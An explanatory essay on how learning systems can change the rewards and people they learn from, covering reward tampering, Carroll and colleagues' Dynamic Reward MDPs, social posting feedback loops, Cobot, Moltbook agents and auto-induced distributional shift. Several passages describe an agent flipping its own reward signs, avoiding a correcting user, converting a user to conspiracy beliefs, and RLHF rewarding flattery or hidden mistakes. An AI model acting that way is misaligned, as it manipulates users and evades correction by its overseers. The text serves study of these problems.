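Suppose an assistant cooks for a woman who rates every meal in an app, and the ratings are its reward. If it serves her a second breakfast, she gives it a low rating because the first one filled her up. The assistant has changed the state but not the function that turns states into ratings, so an ordinary MDP covers this case, as it covered the bridge. If the assistant hacks the app to record top marks whatever she enters, it has interfered with the reward signal. It could also add a little more salt each week until she gives top marks to meals she would once have sent back. In that case the app still works properly and her ratings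 are honest, but the assistant has changed her tastes.

### Tampering with the reward signal

Hacking the app is an example of reward tampering. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyses it with causal diagrams, in which arrows run from each action to whatever it affects. An agent can gain by changing something only if a chain of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to its reward.

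In one example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a small grid and earns reward for what it brings to a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the reward function they implemented mistakenly gives +1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the mistake. The agent can also flip the signs itself by stepping on certain tiles. A standard RL agent that plays optimally makes rocks and diamonds both worth +1 and collects everything.

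One remedy is for the agent to evaluate the future with its current reward function. At step k, it maximises the sum of R(s_t; Θ_k) instead of the sum of R(s_t; Θ_t), where Θ_t is the reward function's settings at step t. The agent then gains nothing by flipping the signs. However, an agent that predicts its own later choices will foresee that it would stop collecting rocks once corrected, so it avoids the user and keeps collecting them. An agent that plans as if it would always follow its current reward function has no reason to avoid the user, and it ends up collecting diamonds. Another remedy is to optimise the reward function that the user would have arrived at if the agent had followed some harmless policy. The proofs for these remedies assume, among other things, that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions.

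As with the delusion box, an MDP can represent the tiles, but its optimal policy is to flip the signs. Everitt and colleagues point out that this counts as tampering only because someone has specified which part of the environment is the reward function and when that function can be trusted. In their example, the designers wanted diamonds throughout, which gives a fixed standard for judging the change. The woman who now likes salty food may have no such standard.

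### Dynamic Reward MDPs

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, introduced the Dynamic Reward MDP (DR-MDP) to describe people who change in this way. It is a tuple

(S, Θ, A, T, R_θ)

S and A are the states and actions, as before. Each θ in the set Θ is now a person's state of mind, including anything that affects how they rate things, such as tastes, beliefs and moods. The transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the joint probability of the next state and state of mind. Each state of mind has its own reward function R_θ(s, a, s′).

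Every R_θ assigns a reward to all possible events, including those that would happen while the person was in a different state of mind. People do have opinions about such events. For example, someone may object today to being happily manipulated next year.

The main example is Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, an AI system can show him conspiracy content, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. His ratings are:

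| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Converted Bob | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the agent adds up the rating that Bob gives at each step. If it keeps showing him conspiracy content, he rates it -100 at the first step and 100 at every later one. The total after two steps is 0, which is worse than the 20 from doing nothing. After three steps it is 100, compared with 30 for doing nothing, and after ten steps it is 800, compared with 100. So for any horizon of three steps or more, the best policy is to convert Bob and keep him converted.

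A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it maximises the expected sum of R_θ over the whole run. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal with respect to every θ the person could reach. Bob's DR-MDP is ambiguous because the optimal policy under natural Bob's ratings never shows him conspiracy content, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, while the optimal policy under converted Bob's ratings always does.

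### Adding Bob's taste to the state

State augmentation works for Bob as it did for the bridge. Once the state includes his state of mind, the rule for how he changes is fixed.

But an MDP needs a single reward for each transition. Natural Bob rates the step at which he is converted −100, and converted Bob rates the same step +100. Recording which Bob is present doesn't determine which rating to use as the reward. This problem didn't arise in the bridge example, because the agent lost one point per step whether or not the bridge stood.

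The obvious choice is to score each step by the rating Bob gives it at the time, since that is the Bob who lives through it. Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward, and maximising it leads the system to convert Bob. Recommenders that use RL to maximise clicks come close to doing this, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment.

Maximizing real-time reward can even lead an agent to act against the preferences of every version of a person. Suppose a person has two possible states of mind, original and influenced, and the agent has two actions, "influence", which leads to the influenced state, and "do nothing", which leads to the original one. The original person rates doing nothing 5 and influence 0, while the influenced person rates them 25 and 20. Both prefer that the agent do nothing, by 5 points. Yet over ten steps, doing nothing throughout earns 50, while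 influencing the person for nine steps and then doing nothing earns 185, because the influenced person rates both actions higher.

A defender of real-time reward could answer that if Bob's numbers are right, converting him is better, since many good days outweigh one bad one. That answer assumes that we can add ratings from different states of mind as if they were on one scale, and that Bob doesn't rate strategically. If natural Bob knew that the agent would add up ten steps, he could prevent his conversion by rating it below −800. Converted Bob could then raise his ratings to make conversion the better choice again, and neither would have a reason to stop.

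### Rating whole trajectories

A designer can use a utility function U(ξ) to rate the complete trajectory ξ, the record of all states, states of mind and actions, instead of rating each step separately. Carroll and colleagues prove that, for any such function, one can convert a DR-MDP into an ordinary MDP with the same optimal policies. In the new MDP, the state includes the whole history, and the reward is 0 until the last step, when it is U(ξ).

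So RL can express any choice of whose ratings count, though this again requires a state that never recurs. But the theorem takes U as given, and choosing U means deciding whose ratings count.

Carroll and colleagues argue that the structure of the DR-MDP can't by itself determine the right U. In their example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to work out. She doesn't want the nudges when she is tired, but once she is energised, she wants them, even for the times when she is tired. Her ratings are the same as Bob's, with nudges in place of conspiracy content. Many people would want the AI to nudge Diana but leave Bob alone, yet any rule based only on the ratings must treat the two cases alike.

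One could object that the model leaves out whatever makes the two cases different, for example that conspiracy theories are mostly false, and that a better model would include it. Carroll and colleagues reply that eliciting everything of this kind from people would be very hard. The objection seems right, since a utility function can treat exercise and conspiracy theories differently if the state records which is which. But somebody has to write that difference into U, and it comes from a judgement about exercise and conspiracy theories, not from anybody's ratings.

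### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing whose ratings count. Most of them have close relatives in existing systems or earlier proposals.

| Objective | What the agent looks for | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The highest sum of ratings, with each step rated by the person as they are at that step | Converts Bob if the horizon is at least three steps |
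| Final reward | The highest sum of ratings, with every step rated by the person as they are at the end | Ignores all earlier wishes, so it converts Bob even with a horizon of one step |
| Initial reward | The highest sum of ratings, with every step rated by the person as they were at the start | Locks in early views, and can still change the person |
| Natural-shifts reward | The highest sum of ratings, with each step rated by the person as they would have been by then without the agent | Can't help people improve on their natural course, and can still push them off it |
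| Constrained real-time reward | The highest real-time reward among policies that leave the person's states of mind to develop as they would have without the agent | Often allows little except doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The highest rating for the next step alone, by the person as they are now | Gives up long plans, and still serves clickbait |
| Privileged reward | The highest sum of ratings by one chosen version of the person | Someone has to choose the version, and the agent can still push the person away from it |
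| ParetoUD | A policy that every version rates at least as high as doing nothing, and that can't be improved for one version without a loss to another | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

An agent that maximizes initial reward can change a person's ratings, even though it counts only the first ones and so seems to gain nothing by changing them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but an AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he hates it and rates each step −10. An agent that serves his initial wish makes him a poet and keeps him one, even though he loses that wish in the process.

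In a less plausible example, the agent changes what a man wants in order to fulfill his original wish. He wants to drink two units of water a day, but he always drinks one unit less than his target. The agent makes him anxious about dehydration, so he raises his target to three and drinks two, as he first wanted. His rating of his own situation falls from −1 to −5.

Optimizing for a person's initial reward function can also keep their preferences from changing. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the agent first meets him, the agent will keep him one, and if he drifts back to his natural state, it will convert him again. Asking him what he wants every few months might not help, because a converted Bob would ask for more conspiracy theories.

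An agent that replans at each step using the person's current ratings would stop encouraging Derek once he hated being a poet. Essentially the same agent let the user correct it in Everitt and colleagues' grid, and it works there because the user's correction is right by assumption. It would leave Bob alone in his natural state, but would feed him conspiracy content if anyone else had converted him.

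Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to fine-tune language models, resembles optimizing final reward. People compare finished responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to score well on the reward model. Because people judge each response after it has influenced them, flattering them or hiding a mistake can raise the score. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is loose. If a whole response counts as a single step, the same training looks more like myopic reward.

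Carroll and colleagues propose their own objective, ParetoUD, where "UD" stands for "unambiguously desirable". It generalises the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's test for nudges, which is that the person should judge the nudge beneficial both before and after it. ParetoUD allows some influence. Taylor, for example, can't decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, but each possible Taylor would rather have either career than stay stuck. ParetoUD therefore rules out doing nothing and accepts a push in either direction. For Bob, Diana and Derek, it recommends doing nothing. But it does let the agent make the man anxious about dehydration, because every version of him rates drinking two units above drinking one.

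Because Bob's and Diana's examples have the same numbers, a system optimizing any of seven of the eight objectives either converts him and nudges her or does neither. Privileged reward can treat the two cases differently, but only if a designer chooses the reward functions of natural Bob and energised Diana by hand.

### How far ahead the agent plans

Carroll and colleagues measure influence against the "natural reward evolution", which is how the person's states of mind would develop if the agent always did nothing. An objective gives an incentive for influence if every optimal policy changes that development. This definition covers side effects as well as deliberate manipulation.

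Earlier researchers disagreed about whether a short planning horizon makes influence less likely. Carroll and colleagues explain the disagreement by separating three effects of a longer horizon. It makes more kinds of influence possible, since an agent that plans five steps ahead can't find a strategy that takes ten. It also gives the benefits of influence more time to outweigh the reward lost in achieving it, as with Bob. But a longer horizon can also include harm that influence causes later, which makes influence less attractive.

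They prove a theorem about the second effect. It applies to DR-MDPs with finitely many states, no randomness and two reward functions, in which the agent can bring about the second reward function but never undo the change. Write r̄ for the long-run average of real-time reward per step. If some policy satisfies

r̄(after influence) > best r̄ without influence

then for every sufficiently long horizon, all optimal policies influence the person. The reason is simple. Reaching the point of influence costs a fixed amount, while the advantage grows with every step. If the person's first rating of the change were −1,000 and the advantage afterwards only 1 per step, the change would still pay after about a thousand steps. (Bob falls just outside the theorem, since he returns to his natural state whenever the agent does nothing.)

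Clickbait works the other way, because it gets a higher rating than a news story today but leaves the user disillusioned and less satisfied with later recommendations. An agent with a horizon of one step serves clickbait. With a longer horizon and real-time reward, it serves news until the last step, then serves clickbait because there are no later recommendations to affect. The robot with the worn motors should likewise save its running for the days before it retires. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, but longer horizons could also allow a recommender to find strategies that make users addicted, which take longer to produce reward.

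No single horizon need separate safe agents from unsafe ones. In one of Carroll and colleagues' constructed examples, doing nothing earns 1 per step. Influence costs 10 in each of the first two steps and then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually falling below zero. The totals for a few horizons are:

| Horizon | Influence | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 10 | 6 |
| 15 | 19 | 15 |
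| 16 | 15 | 16 |

Influence is optimal only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. The theorem doesn't apply here because the benefits of influence don't last.

It can also be hard to tell what a system's horizon is. Many recommenders choose each item separately by predicting a longer-term result, such as how much longer the user will watch in that session. Such a system looks myopic, but its predictions serve as Q-values. When the company retrains it on data produced by its own choices, each round improves the policy for the longer-term measure. If the predictions were accurate enough, the system would converge to the policy that a long-horizon RL agent would learn. Carroll and colleagues caution that real recommenders are more complicated. Experiments are needed to test whether learners actually pursue influence when it increases their reward.

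### Influence without anyone intending it

Three of the eight objectives (natural-shifts reward, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD) compare the agent with one that does nothing. What doing nothing would mean is easy to imagine in Bob's case but less clear for a chatbot, and Carroll and colleagues admit that the baseline is hard to define in practice.

*Deflecting the Value Compass*, a 2026 experiment, illustrates the difficulty. Participants made judgements after talking to a language model. The model's instructions named no values, didn't tell it which way to persuade people, and told it to leave the recommendation to the participant.

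Their priorities still shifted towards personal concerns, although the effect faded. An assistant can therefore affect people's priorities even when it tries not to influence them. An objective that uses such an assistant as its baseline would treat these effects as changes that would have happened without any assistant.

Other influence lasts longer. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that short conversations made people's moral judgements stricter or more lenient, depending on the condition, and that the shift was still there after 14 days. An agent can exploit a shift only while it lasts, so a two-week shift lets it plan for rewards much further away than a shift that fades within an hour.

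Some people object to deliberate influence as such. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18 percent of respondents opposed AI that advances a position and tries to influence users, often because they wanted to make their own decisions. Leaving the decision to the user would meet that wish, but the model in the value-priorities experiment also had instructions to do that.

### Which influence is acceptable

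Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that influence is unavoidable and propose limiting it. They criticise ParetoUD because, they argue, inaction always satisfies it. But inaction is guaranteed to satisfy only half of the objective, the requirement to be no worse than doing nothing. Taylor's case shows that inaction fails ParetoUD when every version of the person would prefer something else. Carroll and colleagues share Kanwal and Tran's broader complaint that the objective would often recommend inaction in real situations.

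In Kanwal and Tran's model, the agent maximises an estimate of the person's well-being, subject to limits on how it may change them. Preferences come in layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. One limit, inner coherence, caps the total conflict between these layers over time. Another, reflective endorsement, caps how dissatisfied the person would be with the whole trajectory, looking back from its end.

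The layers add information that was missing from the numbers for Bob and Diana. If Diana thinks of herself as someone who keeps fit, a nudge brings her short-term wants into line with her identity, and this coherence is a reason in favour of the nudge. Reflective endorsement helps much less because it relies on the person's judgement after the change. Once converted, Bob would look back on his conversion with satisfaction, so this limit has the same weakness as final reward. Kanwal and Tran also want people's values to stay epistemically grounded, which may be the most useful requirement for Bob because his new tastes depend on false beliefs. Someone has to set a threshold for each of these limits.

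*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, judges a change of values by how it came about. It counts the change as genuine moral learning if the user reflects on the AI's view, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that the new view is authentically theirs. A utility function over trajectories could include such a test, since the trajectory contains the conversation, where an observer can check for signs of reflection. The feeling of authenticity is harder to use, because a skilful manipulator would produce it too.

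Sometimes the influence is meant to help the learner infer what the person wants. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) studies ways to get people to state their preferences in the form that a learning algorithm assumes. For instance, the algorithm may assume that people prefer whichever stretch of behaviour collected more reward, when they also consider how good the position was at the end. The aim is to change how people answer without changing what they want.

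A DR-MDP has trouble representing that distinction. Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function as whatever a state-of-the-art method would learn from them in their present state of mind. By that definition, teaching someone to answer differently changes their reward function, even if what they want hasn't changed. Carroll and colleagues chose this definition because they doubt that anyone can find a person's true reward function, if there is one. A DR-MDP therefore separates a clearer answer from a new desire only if the learning method does.

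## Posting to an audience that the posts select and train

Unlike Bob and Diana, who stay with their AI systems however much their tastes change, the readers of an account on a social platform can leave. We can treat a person or program that posts there as an RL agent whose actions are posts and whose reward is other people's response, such as likes, shares and replies. Posts can affect this reward by changing who reads them, since disappointed readers leave and others arrive, or by changing what the same readers like.

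### Calm readers and angry readers

Suppose an account has 100 readers, of whom 60 prefer calm posts and 40 prefer angry ones. Each reader likes a post of their preferred kind with probability 0.5 and a post of the other kind with probability 0.1. A calm post then gets 0.5 × 60 + 0.1 × 40 = 34 likes on average, and an angry one gets 26. After each post, a tenth of the readers who prefer the other kind leave, and the same number of new readers who prefer the kind just posted replace them.

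This is an MDP whose state is c, the number of readers who prefer calm posts. On average:

- calm post: reward 10 + 0.4c, next state 10 + 0.9c
- angry post: reward 50 − 0.4c, next state 0.9c

The table shows what happens to an account that posts only angry posts.

| Angry posts so far | Readers who prefer calm | Likes for a calm post | Likes for an angry post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 34 | 26 |
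| 1 | 54 | 31.6 | 28.4 |
| 2 | 48.6 | 29.4 | 30.6 |
| 10 | 20.9 | 18.4 | 41.6 |
| 20 | 7.3 | 12.9 | 47.1 |

A poster who knew c and these rules would post calmly from the start. A calm post earns more at once and also makes the next calm post more rewarding, so this policy is best for every discount factor. But a poster who has to learn from likes might happen to start with two angry posts. From then on, angry posts earn more than calm ones, and each angry post widens the gap. If the poster starts calmly instead, calm posts keep earning more, and their lead grows in the same way. Both posters end up near 50 likes per post, so the likes reinforce whichever habit came first. Both habits are stable in the performative RL sense because each is the best policy for the audience it produces.

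If the poster tests both kinds by alternating between them, each post drives away some of the readers that the previous one attracted, and both kinds settle at about 29 likes. The poster would conclude that tone makes no difference, while getting 21 fewer likes per post than by sticking to either kind.

The habit a poster forms first can also be the one that earns fewer likes in the long run. Suppose that readers who prefer angry posts like them with probability only 0.4. A poster whose readers all prefer angry posts then earns 40 likes per angry post. If the readers all preferred calm posts, each calm post would earn 50, but the first calm post after the switch earns only 10. Each of the first 14 calm posts earns less than an angry post would have, and the total number of likes catches up with what angry posts would have earned only after 40 calm posts. If posting continues forever, switching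 is worthwhile only when the discount factor γ is above about 0.97.

### What the poster cannot see

The poster sees the number of likes and the number of readers, which is always 100 in this example. The poster can't see how many of those readers are calm, so the problem is a POMDP. A poster who knew the rules could estimate this from the likes, since an angry post that earns 30 likes suggests about 50 calm readers. But chance alone typically moves the count by about four likes, which shifts the estimate by ten readers.

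Like counts also can't distinguish between readers who leave and readers who change. Suppose that nobody ever leaves, but that after each post a tenth of the disappointed readers come to prefer that kind of post. Every number in the table stays the same. Yet if the calm readers have left, they are reading something else and still like what they liked before. If they have changed, the account has altered their tastes, and the question of whose preferences should count arises again. To tell the two cases apart, someone would have to follow the same readers over time. (Either way, the poster has shifted the distribution of its own feedback, an example of auto-induced distributional shift.)

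Platforms often hide disapproval as well. In *Social media feedback and extreme opinion expression*, Konovalova, Le Mens and Schöll (2023) point out that posters can easily see counts of likes and retweets but not of negative reactions. In their simulations of a learning model, people generally expressed more extreme opinions when the negative counts were missing. The two groups of readers illustrate one possible reason. Suppose calm readers dislike an angry post with probability 0.5, while angry readers ignore most calm posts. A poster who could subtract dislikes from likes would need seven angry posts, instead of two, before another angry post looked better than a calm one.

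### Cobot in the Living Room

Cobot, an early RL agent, had to learn from an audience that could leave. It was a program in LambdaMOO, a text-based virtual world founded in 1990, where users moved between rooms and chatted. It spent most of its time in the Living Room, usually with 5 to 20 users. In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues describe how they added RL so that it could start conversations by itself.

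Every few minutes, Cobot chose one of nine actions. It could stay silent, introduce two users to each other, comment on the mood of the room, or raise a topic from sport or politics in one of four ways. The other two actions started a "roll call", a local word game in which someone announces a phrase such as "tired of Lewinsky" and everyone who agrees joins in.

Users could reward or punish Cobot with two special commands. Hugging or spanking it also counted as feedback, but carried less weight. When feedback arrived before Cobot's next action, Cobot applied it to the current action and also to earlier ones. It learned a separate policy for each user and acted on a mixture of the policies of everyone present, partly to keep any one enthusiastic user from dominating its behaviour.

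Between May and October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, about one for every 20 actions. Of these users, 218 gave feedback 20 times or fewer, and for most people Cobot's policy stayed close to random. User M, who gave feedback 594 times, wanted roll calls, and Cobot's policy for M chose them with probability 0.99. User S gave feedback only 69 times but clearly preferred comments on the room. Cobot's policy for S chose these with probability 0.38, compared with 0.11 for a random choice. When M entered the room, Cobot's behaviour shifted strongly towards roll calls.

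However, Cobot's average reward, the usual measure of success in RL, fell over the five months. Isbell and colleagues give two explanations: users grew bored with things they had enjoyed when they were new, and once Cobot behaved as they wished, they saw no need to keep saying so. M and S both gave less feedback as Cobot learned what they liked.

State augmentation can help an agent account for some of its users' boredom. Cobot's state recorded whether it had already used a roll call's text, and Cobot learned that one user disliked repeats. Silence is harder to interpret, because a contented user and a bored one may both give no reward. An agent that maximises total feedback would therefore value a satisfied, silent user less than one who still praises it.

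Cobot had changed its audience even before it used RL. When it did little but sit in the Living Room, users there directed about 3 of every 1,000 actions at it. *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006) reports that this rose to more than 50 after Cobot began telling users who interacted with whom. Users brought others to the room to play with it, and people who had ignored it joined in. Some competed to move up its list of favourite playmates.

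The RL design largely excluded such effects because each policy learned from one user's feedback. Any rewards from newcomers went into the newcomers' own policies, so the policy that had attracted them got no credit.

### Fitting RL models to human posting

Isbell and colleagues wrote Cobot's learning rule themselves, but researchers who study people who post on social media have to infer the rule from behaviour. Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, compare posting to pressing the only lever in a Skinner box, a chamber in which psychologists reward animals for pressing levers. Their model predicts when a person will post next, but not what the person will post.

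Let τ be the time between two posts, R the likes for the latest one, C the effort of posting, and R̄ the person's running estimate of the average reward. The model compares the likes with two costs:

δ = R − C/τ − R̄τ

Posting in quick succession takes effort, while waiting means missing likes the person could have earned by posting sooner. For a given R, δ is highest at τ = √(C/R̄), so a fourfold rise in average reward halves the ideal gap between posts. The model adjusts the gap by trial and error. If the latest gap was longer than the one before, the next tends to be longer still when δ was positive and shorter when δ was negative.

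Lindström and colleagues tested whether a reward-learning model explains when people post, using about 1.05 million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and three forums about fashion and gardening. On Instagram, the gaps between posts were about 18 percent (8 hours) shorter when the estimated average reward was high than when it was low. On the forums, they were 8 to 18 percent shorter. The learning model explained the timing better than a model without learning for about 70 percent of the Instagram users.

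They also ran an experiment in which 176 people posted memes for 25 minutes and received likes that supposedly came from other participants. Participants waited 10.9 percent longer between posts when each post got 0 to 9 likes than when it got 10 to 19. This is good evidence that likes can cause people to post sooner, at least over a few minutes.

In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise moral outrage and applied it to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. Half of the users had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the US Supreme Court, and the other half about a passenger whom United Airlines had forcibly removed from a plane. If a user's outraged tweets got twice the usual likes and shares one day, the user expressed 2 to 3 percent more outrage the next day. Brady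 and colleagues call this effect small but argue that it could add up over time and across a network.

In two experiments with 120 people each, participants chose 30 times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one. When outrage earned more likes, they learned to choose it more often. In the second experiment, one group got more likes for neutral tweets and learned to choose those. So people can learn whichever habit their audience rewards, as in the two-group example.

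### Small effects and strong habits

Later work suggests that likes have a weaker influence on posting. Mirea, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Reinforcement Effect of Social Media Likes in Depression*, analysed more than 17 million posts by 7,736 Twitter users in three datasets. They compared each user's days with that user's average and controlled for how much the user had posted the day before. In the largest dataset, one standard deviation more likes per post was followed by 0.03 standard deviations more posts the next day. The second dataset showed no clear effect, and the third showed a slightly negative one (−0.017). In all three datasets, the link was more positive in people with depression or more depressive symptoms, but these differences were also very small.

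These results show that the size and even the direction of the effect depend on whom researchers study and how they measure it. They don't directly contradict the results of Lindström and colleagues, who modelled the gaps between posts with a slowly changing average instead of counting the next day's posts.

Many people also receive too few likes to learn much from them. Nitsch (2024) notes that the median tweet by the median user gets no likes, and asks why such users still post. Habit may be part of the reason. Anderson and Wood (2023) argue that after enough repetition, an app's layout and notifications can prompt people to post with little thought. Neuroscience News reports their finding that likes, comments and shares had less effect on frequent, habitual users than on new or infrequent ones.

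Models that include both habit and reward now seem more plausible than models with only one. *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media* found a mixture of the two in 2,696 Twitter users, with more habit among frequent posters and more reward learning among younger people and women. da Silva Pinho, Céspedes Izquierdo and colleagues (2024), in *Youths' sensitivity to social media feedback*, likewise found that adolescents responded more to likes than adults did, using 1.6 million posts by 16,613 Instagram users. Sero and Lindström (2026), in *Habit, Reward, and Social Learning In Online Posting Behaviour*, added a third influence, the posts people see from others, and found signs of all three in 3.3 million posts by 500 users of Bluesky, a platform similar to Twitter.

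Habit would strengthen the lock-in in the two-group example. A poster who turned angry and then stopped paying attention to likes would keep posting angrily, and the account would keep attracting readers who like angry posts.

### Models with a fixed audience

These models mostly describe how likes change posting and leave out how posting changes the supply of likes. When Lindström and colleagues simulated their model, they drew everyone's likes from the same random distribution, whatever the simulated people had posted before. When they fitted it to real users, they took the likes from the data instead of modelling them. In both teams' experiments, the researchers set how many likes each post received. That is the right way to test whether likes affect behaviour, but it means that posts could not cause the audience to leave or change its mind.

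Brady and colleagues controlled for how many followers each user had, but not for what those followers liked. In the two-group example, the number of readers never changes. They also found that users in more ideologically extreme networks expressed more outrage and adjusted less to feedback. They consider it highly likely that users learn outrage from more extreme networks and also that users who express outrage choose such networks.

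Some tools for posters make the same assumption. *Amplifying Your Social Media Presence* (2025) tests prompts for having a language model rewrite a new post to make it more popular. The prompts include posts the audience has interacted with, or a summary of the audience's interests. They treat those interests as given and don't account for whom the rewritten posts will attract.

Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2026), in *DIRECT*, come closer to separating an audience's makeup from its reactions. They analysed 232,088 sponsored beauty posts by 1,527 Instagram creators and scored each image on 11 aspects of style. They compared creators with one another to see which styles go with popular accounts, and compared each creator's posts with that creator's own average to see how an existing audience reacts to a change. The two comparisons gave opposite results for 4 of the 11 aspects. For instance,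 creators who favoured warm colours got fewer likes than others, but a given creator's warmer posts did slightly better than the same creator's cooler ones.

Advice based on a single average over all posts mixes these two patterns. Liu and colleagues tested such advice on creators they had left out of the analysis and found that it produced a 31 percent smaller gain in engagement than the within-creator estimates did. Those estimates assume that nothing else about a post, such as the product it advertises, explains the difference.

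Even the better advice applies only to the next post to the current audience. In the two-group example, comparing long-established calm and angry accounts would show that they are equally popular, and comparing posts within each account would show that any change of tone loses likes. Both findings would be correct, but neither would show that an account can change its tone and, after a period of fewer likes, do just as well as before.

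To measure that longer effect, a platform could recruit people opening new accounts, randomly assign each to post calmly or angrily for several months, and then ask them all to switch tones for a week. If each audience preferred the tone it was used to, the posts had shaped the audience. Individual users' reading records would show how many had changed their tastes and how many had replaced readers who left.

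### Creators who watch their numbers

Some creators revise their work much more thoroughly than a model of posting times can capture. *Audience in the Loop* (2026) describes makers of micro-dramas, short serials for social media, who use views, likes, comments, completion rates and the share of viewers who pay to adjust the content, the pace of production and how they charge. Completion and payment data can show that viewers lose interest, which a like count can't. But these data describe the people who are still watching, and don't show what would have kept those who left earlier.

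Other creators get little feedback and don't always want more. In *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (2026), people who build custom feeds on Bluesky report that they rarely hear from users, who have no direct way to comment through the feed itself. The builders rely on analytics such as likes and daily active users, or ask for comments elsewhere. One says of the analytics, "These metrics don't really affect what I do." Builders act on many of the comments they receive but make the final decision themselves. An RL model whose only reward is audience response would miss the role of their own judgment.

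### AI agents with an audience of AI agents

Moltbook, a Reddit-like site for AI agents only, opened in January 2026. Agents can post, comment and vote, and votes count toward a reputation score called karma. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) reproduces a Moltbook homepage that lists over 2.8 million agents and 12 million comments. In theory, this is a large population of learners that reward one another.

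The evidence that agents learn from this reward is mixed. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) checked whether an agent's next posts were closer in meaning to its earlier successes or failures. On average they were equally close to both, much as they would be if the feedback were randomly shuffled. By contrast, *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, found that agents posted more after receiving many upvotes and that their later posts drifted away from their stated personas.

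Both results can be true. An agent can post more often without posting more of what earned the votes, and it can drift from its persona without moving towards what readers like. *Form Without Function* (2026) suggests a different cause for some changes in activity, since it found that posting volume and upvote rates shifted when the platform changed the agents' instructions. The agents' uniform vocabulary and flattering tone persisted, and the paper attributes both to the underlying models.

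Most agents on Moltbook would have few upvotes to learn from. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites an analysis in which a tenth of the posts received 97 percent of all upvotes. A language model's weights also normally stay the same while an agent uses it, so a vote can affect later posts only if the agent reads it or keeps a record of it. Only 254 users gave Cobot feedback, but every reward they gave changed its policy, so it is a better test of RL with a live audience than Moltbook.

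## When a learner exploits its influence on its own training data

Votes on Moltbook rarely change the agents that receive them, but many companies retrain their systems on what users click, like or rate. By then, the system's earlier outputs have influenced who those users are and what they want. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) named this effect auto-induced distributional shift (ADS), a change in a learner's input data caused by the learner's own behaviour. In a recommender, different users can arrive, or the same users can start clicking on different things. A poster could not distinguish these two forms of ADS using like counts.

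ADS can be what the designers want, as when a system that warns drivers of collisions prevents some of the crashes it predicts. It can also do harm without helping the learner. A model trained on hospital records might rate pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk because doctors had treated them more aggressively than others. If doctors relied on the model and treated these patients less aggressively, the patients would do worse and the model's predictions would become less accurate. To show that a learner exploits its influence, researchers must therefore show that it shifted its data, that the shift raises its score, and that its training favours the behaviour for that reason.

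### Present, revealed and pursued

Krueger and colleagues use three terms to separate these conditions. If designers score a news recommender by how accurately it predicts clicks, it can raise its score by learning more about its users or by making them more predictable, for instance by driving away those whose clicks are hard to predict.

- The incentive to drive users away is present if doing so would raise the score.
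- It is revealed to a learner if that learner, given enough capacity and training, would learn the behaviour more often than chance. Otherwise it is hidden.
- The learner pursues it if it actually drives users away.

A recommender that learns only from the current click never connects today's recommendation with next month's users, so the incentive is present but hidden. Even when training reveals the incentive, a learner may not pursue it, because the strategy is too hard to find or another way of improving works better. So when a large system behaves well, it is hard to tell whether the incentive was hidden or the learner failed to pursue it. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two tests so simple that a learner would almost certainly find the strategy if its training revealed the incentive.

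(Hiding an incentive to change people isn't the same as rewarding a learner for keeping them as they are. A recommender with no stake in its users' tastes would leave them free to change their minds for good reasons.)

### A worse guess that makes the next target easier

In the prediction test, a learner guesses two random numbers, A and B, at every step. Both average zero, so the best guess for each is 0. But whenever the learner's guess for B is above 0.5, A will be exactly 0 at the next step.

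Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. A learner that always guesses 0 has an expected squared error of 1 on each, or 2 in total. A learner that always guesses just above 0.5 for B has a higher error on B, about 1.25, but none on A, so its total error is much lower.

Ordinary gradient descent does not find this strategy because it adjusts each guess to reduce the current error, and the current guess for B has no effect on the current value of A. In the experiments, plain learners kept their guesses near 0 and passed.

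Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training (PBT), a common way of tuning learning rates. PBT trains many learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment. After every T steps, it replaces the worst 20 percent with copies of the best 20 percent and randomly adjusts every learner's learning rate. The researchers did not change the error measure, but learners in large populations now often guessed above 0.5 for B.

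### A prisoner's dilemma against one's own past

The other test uses RL. An agent plays a prisoner's dilemma in which its opponent's move is its own previous action. Its rewards are:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

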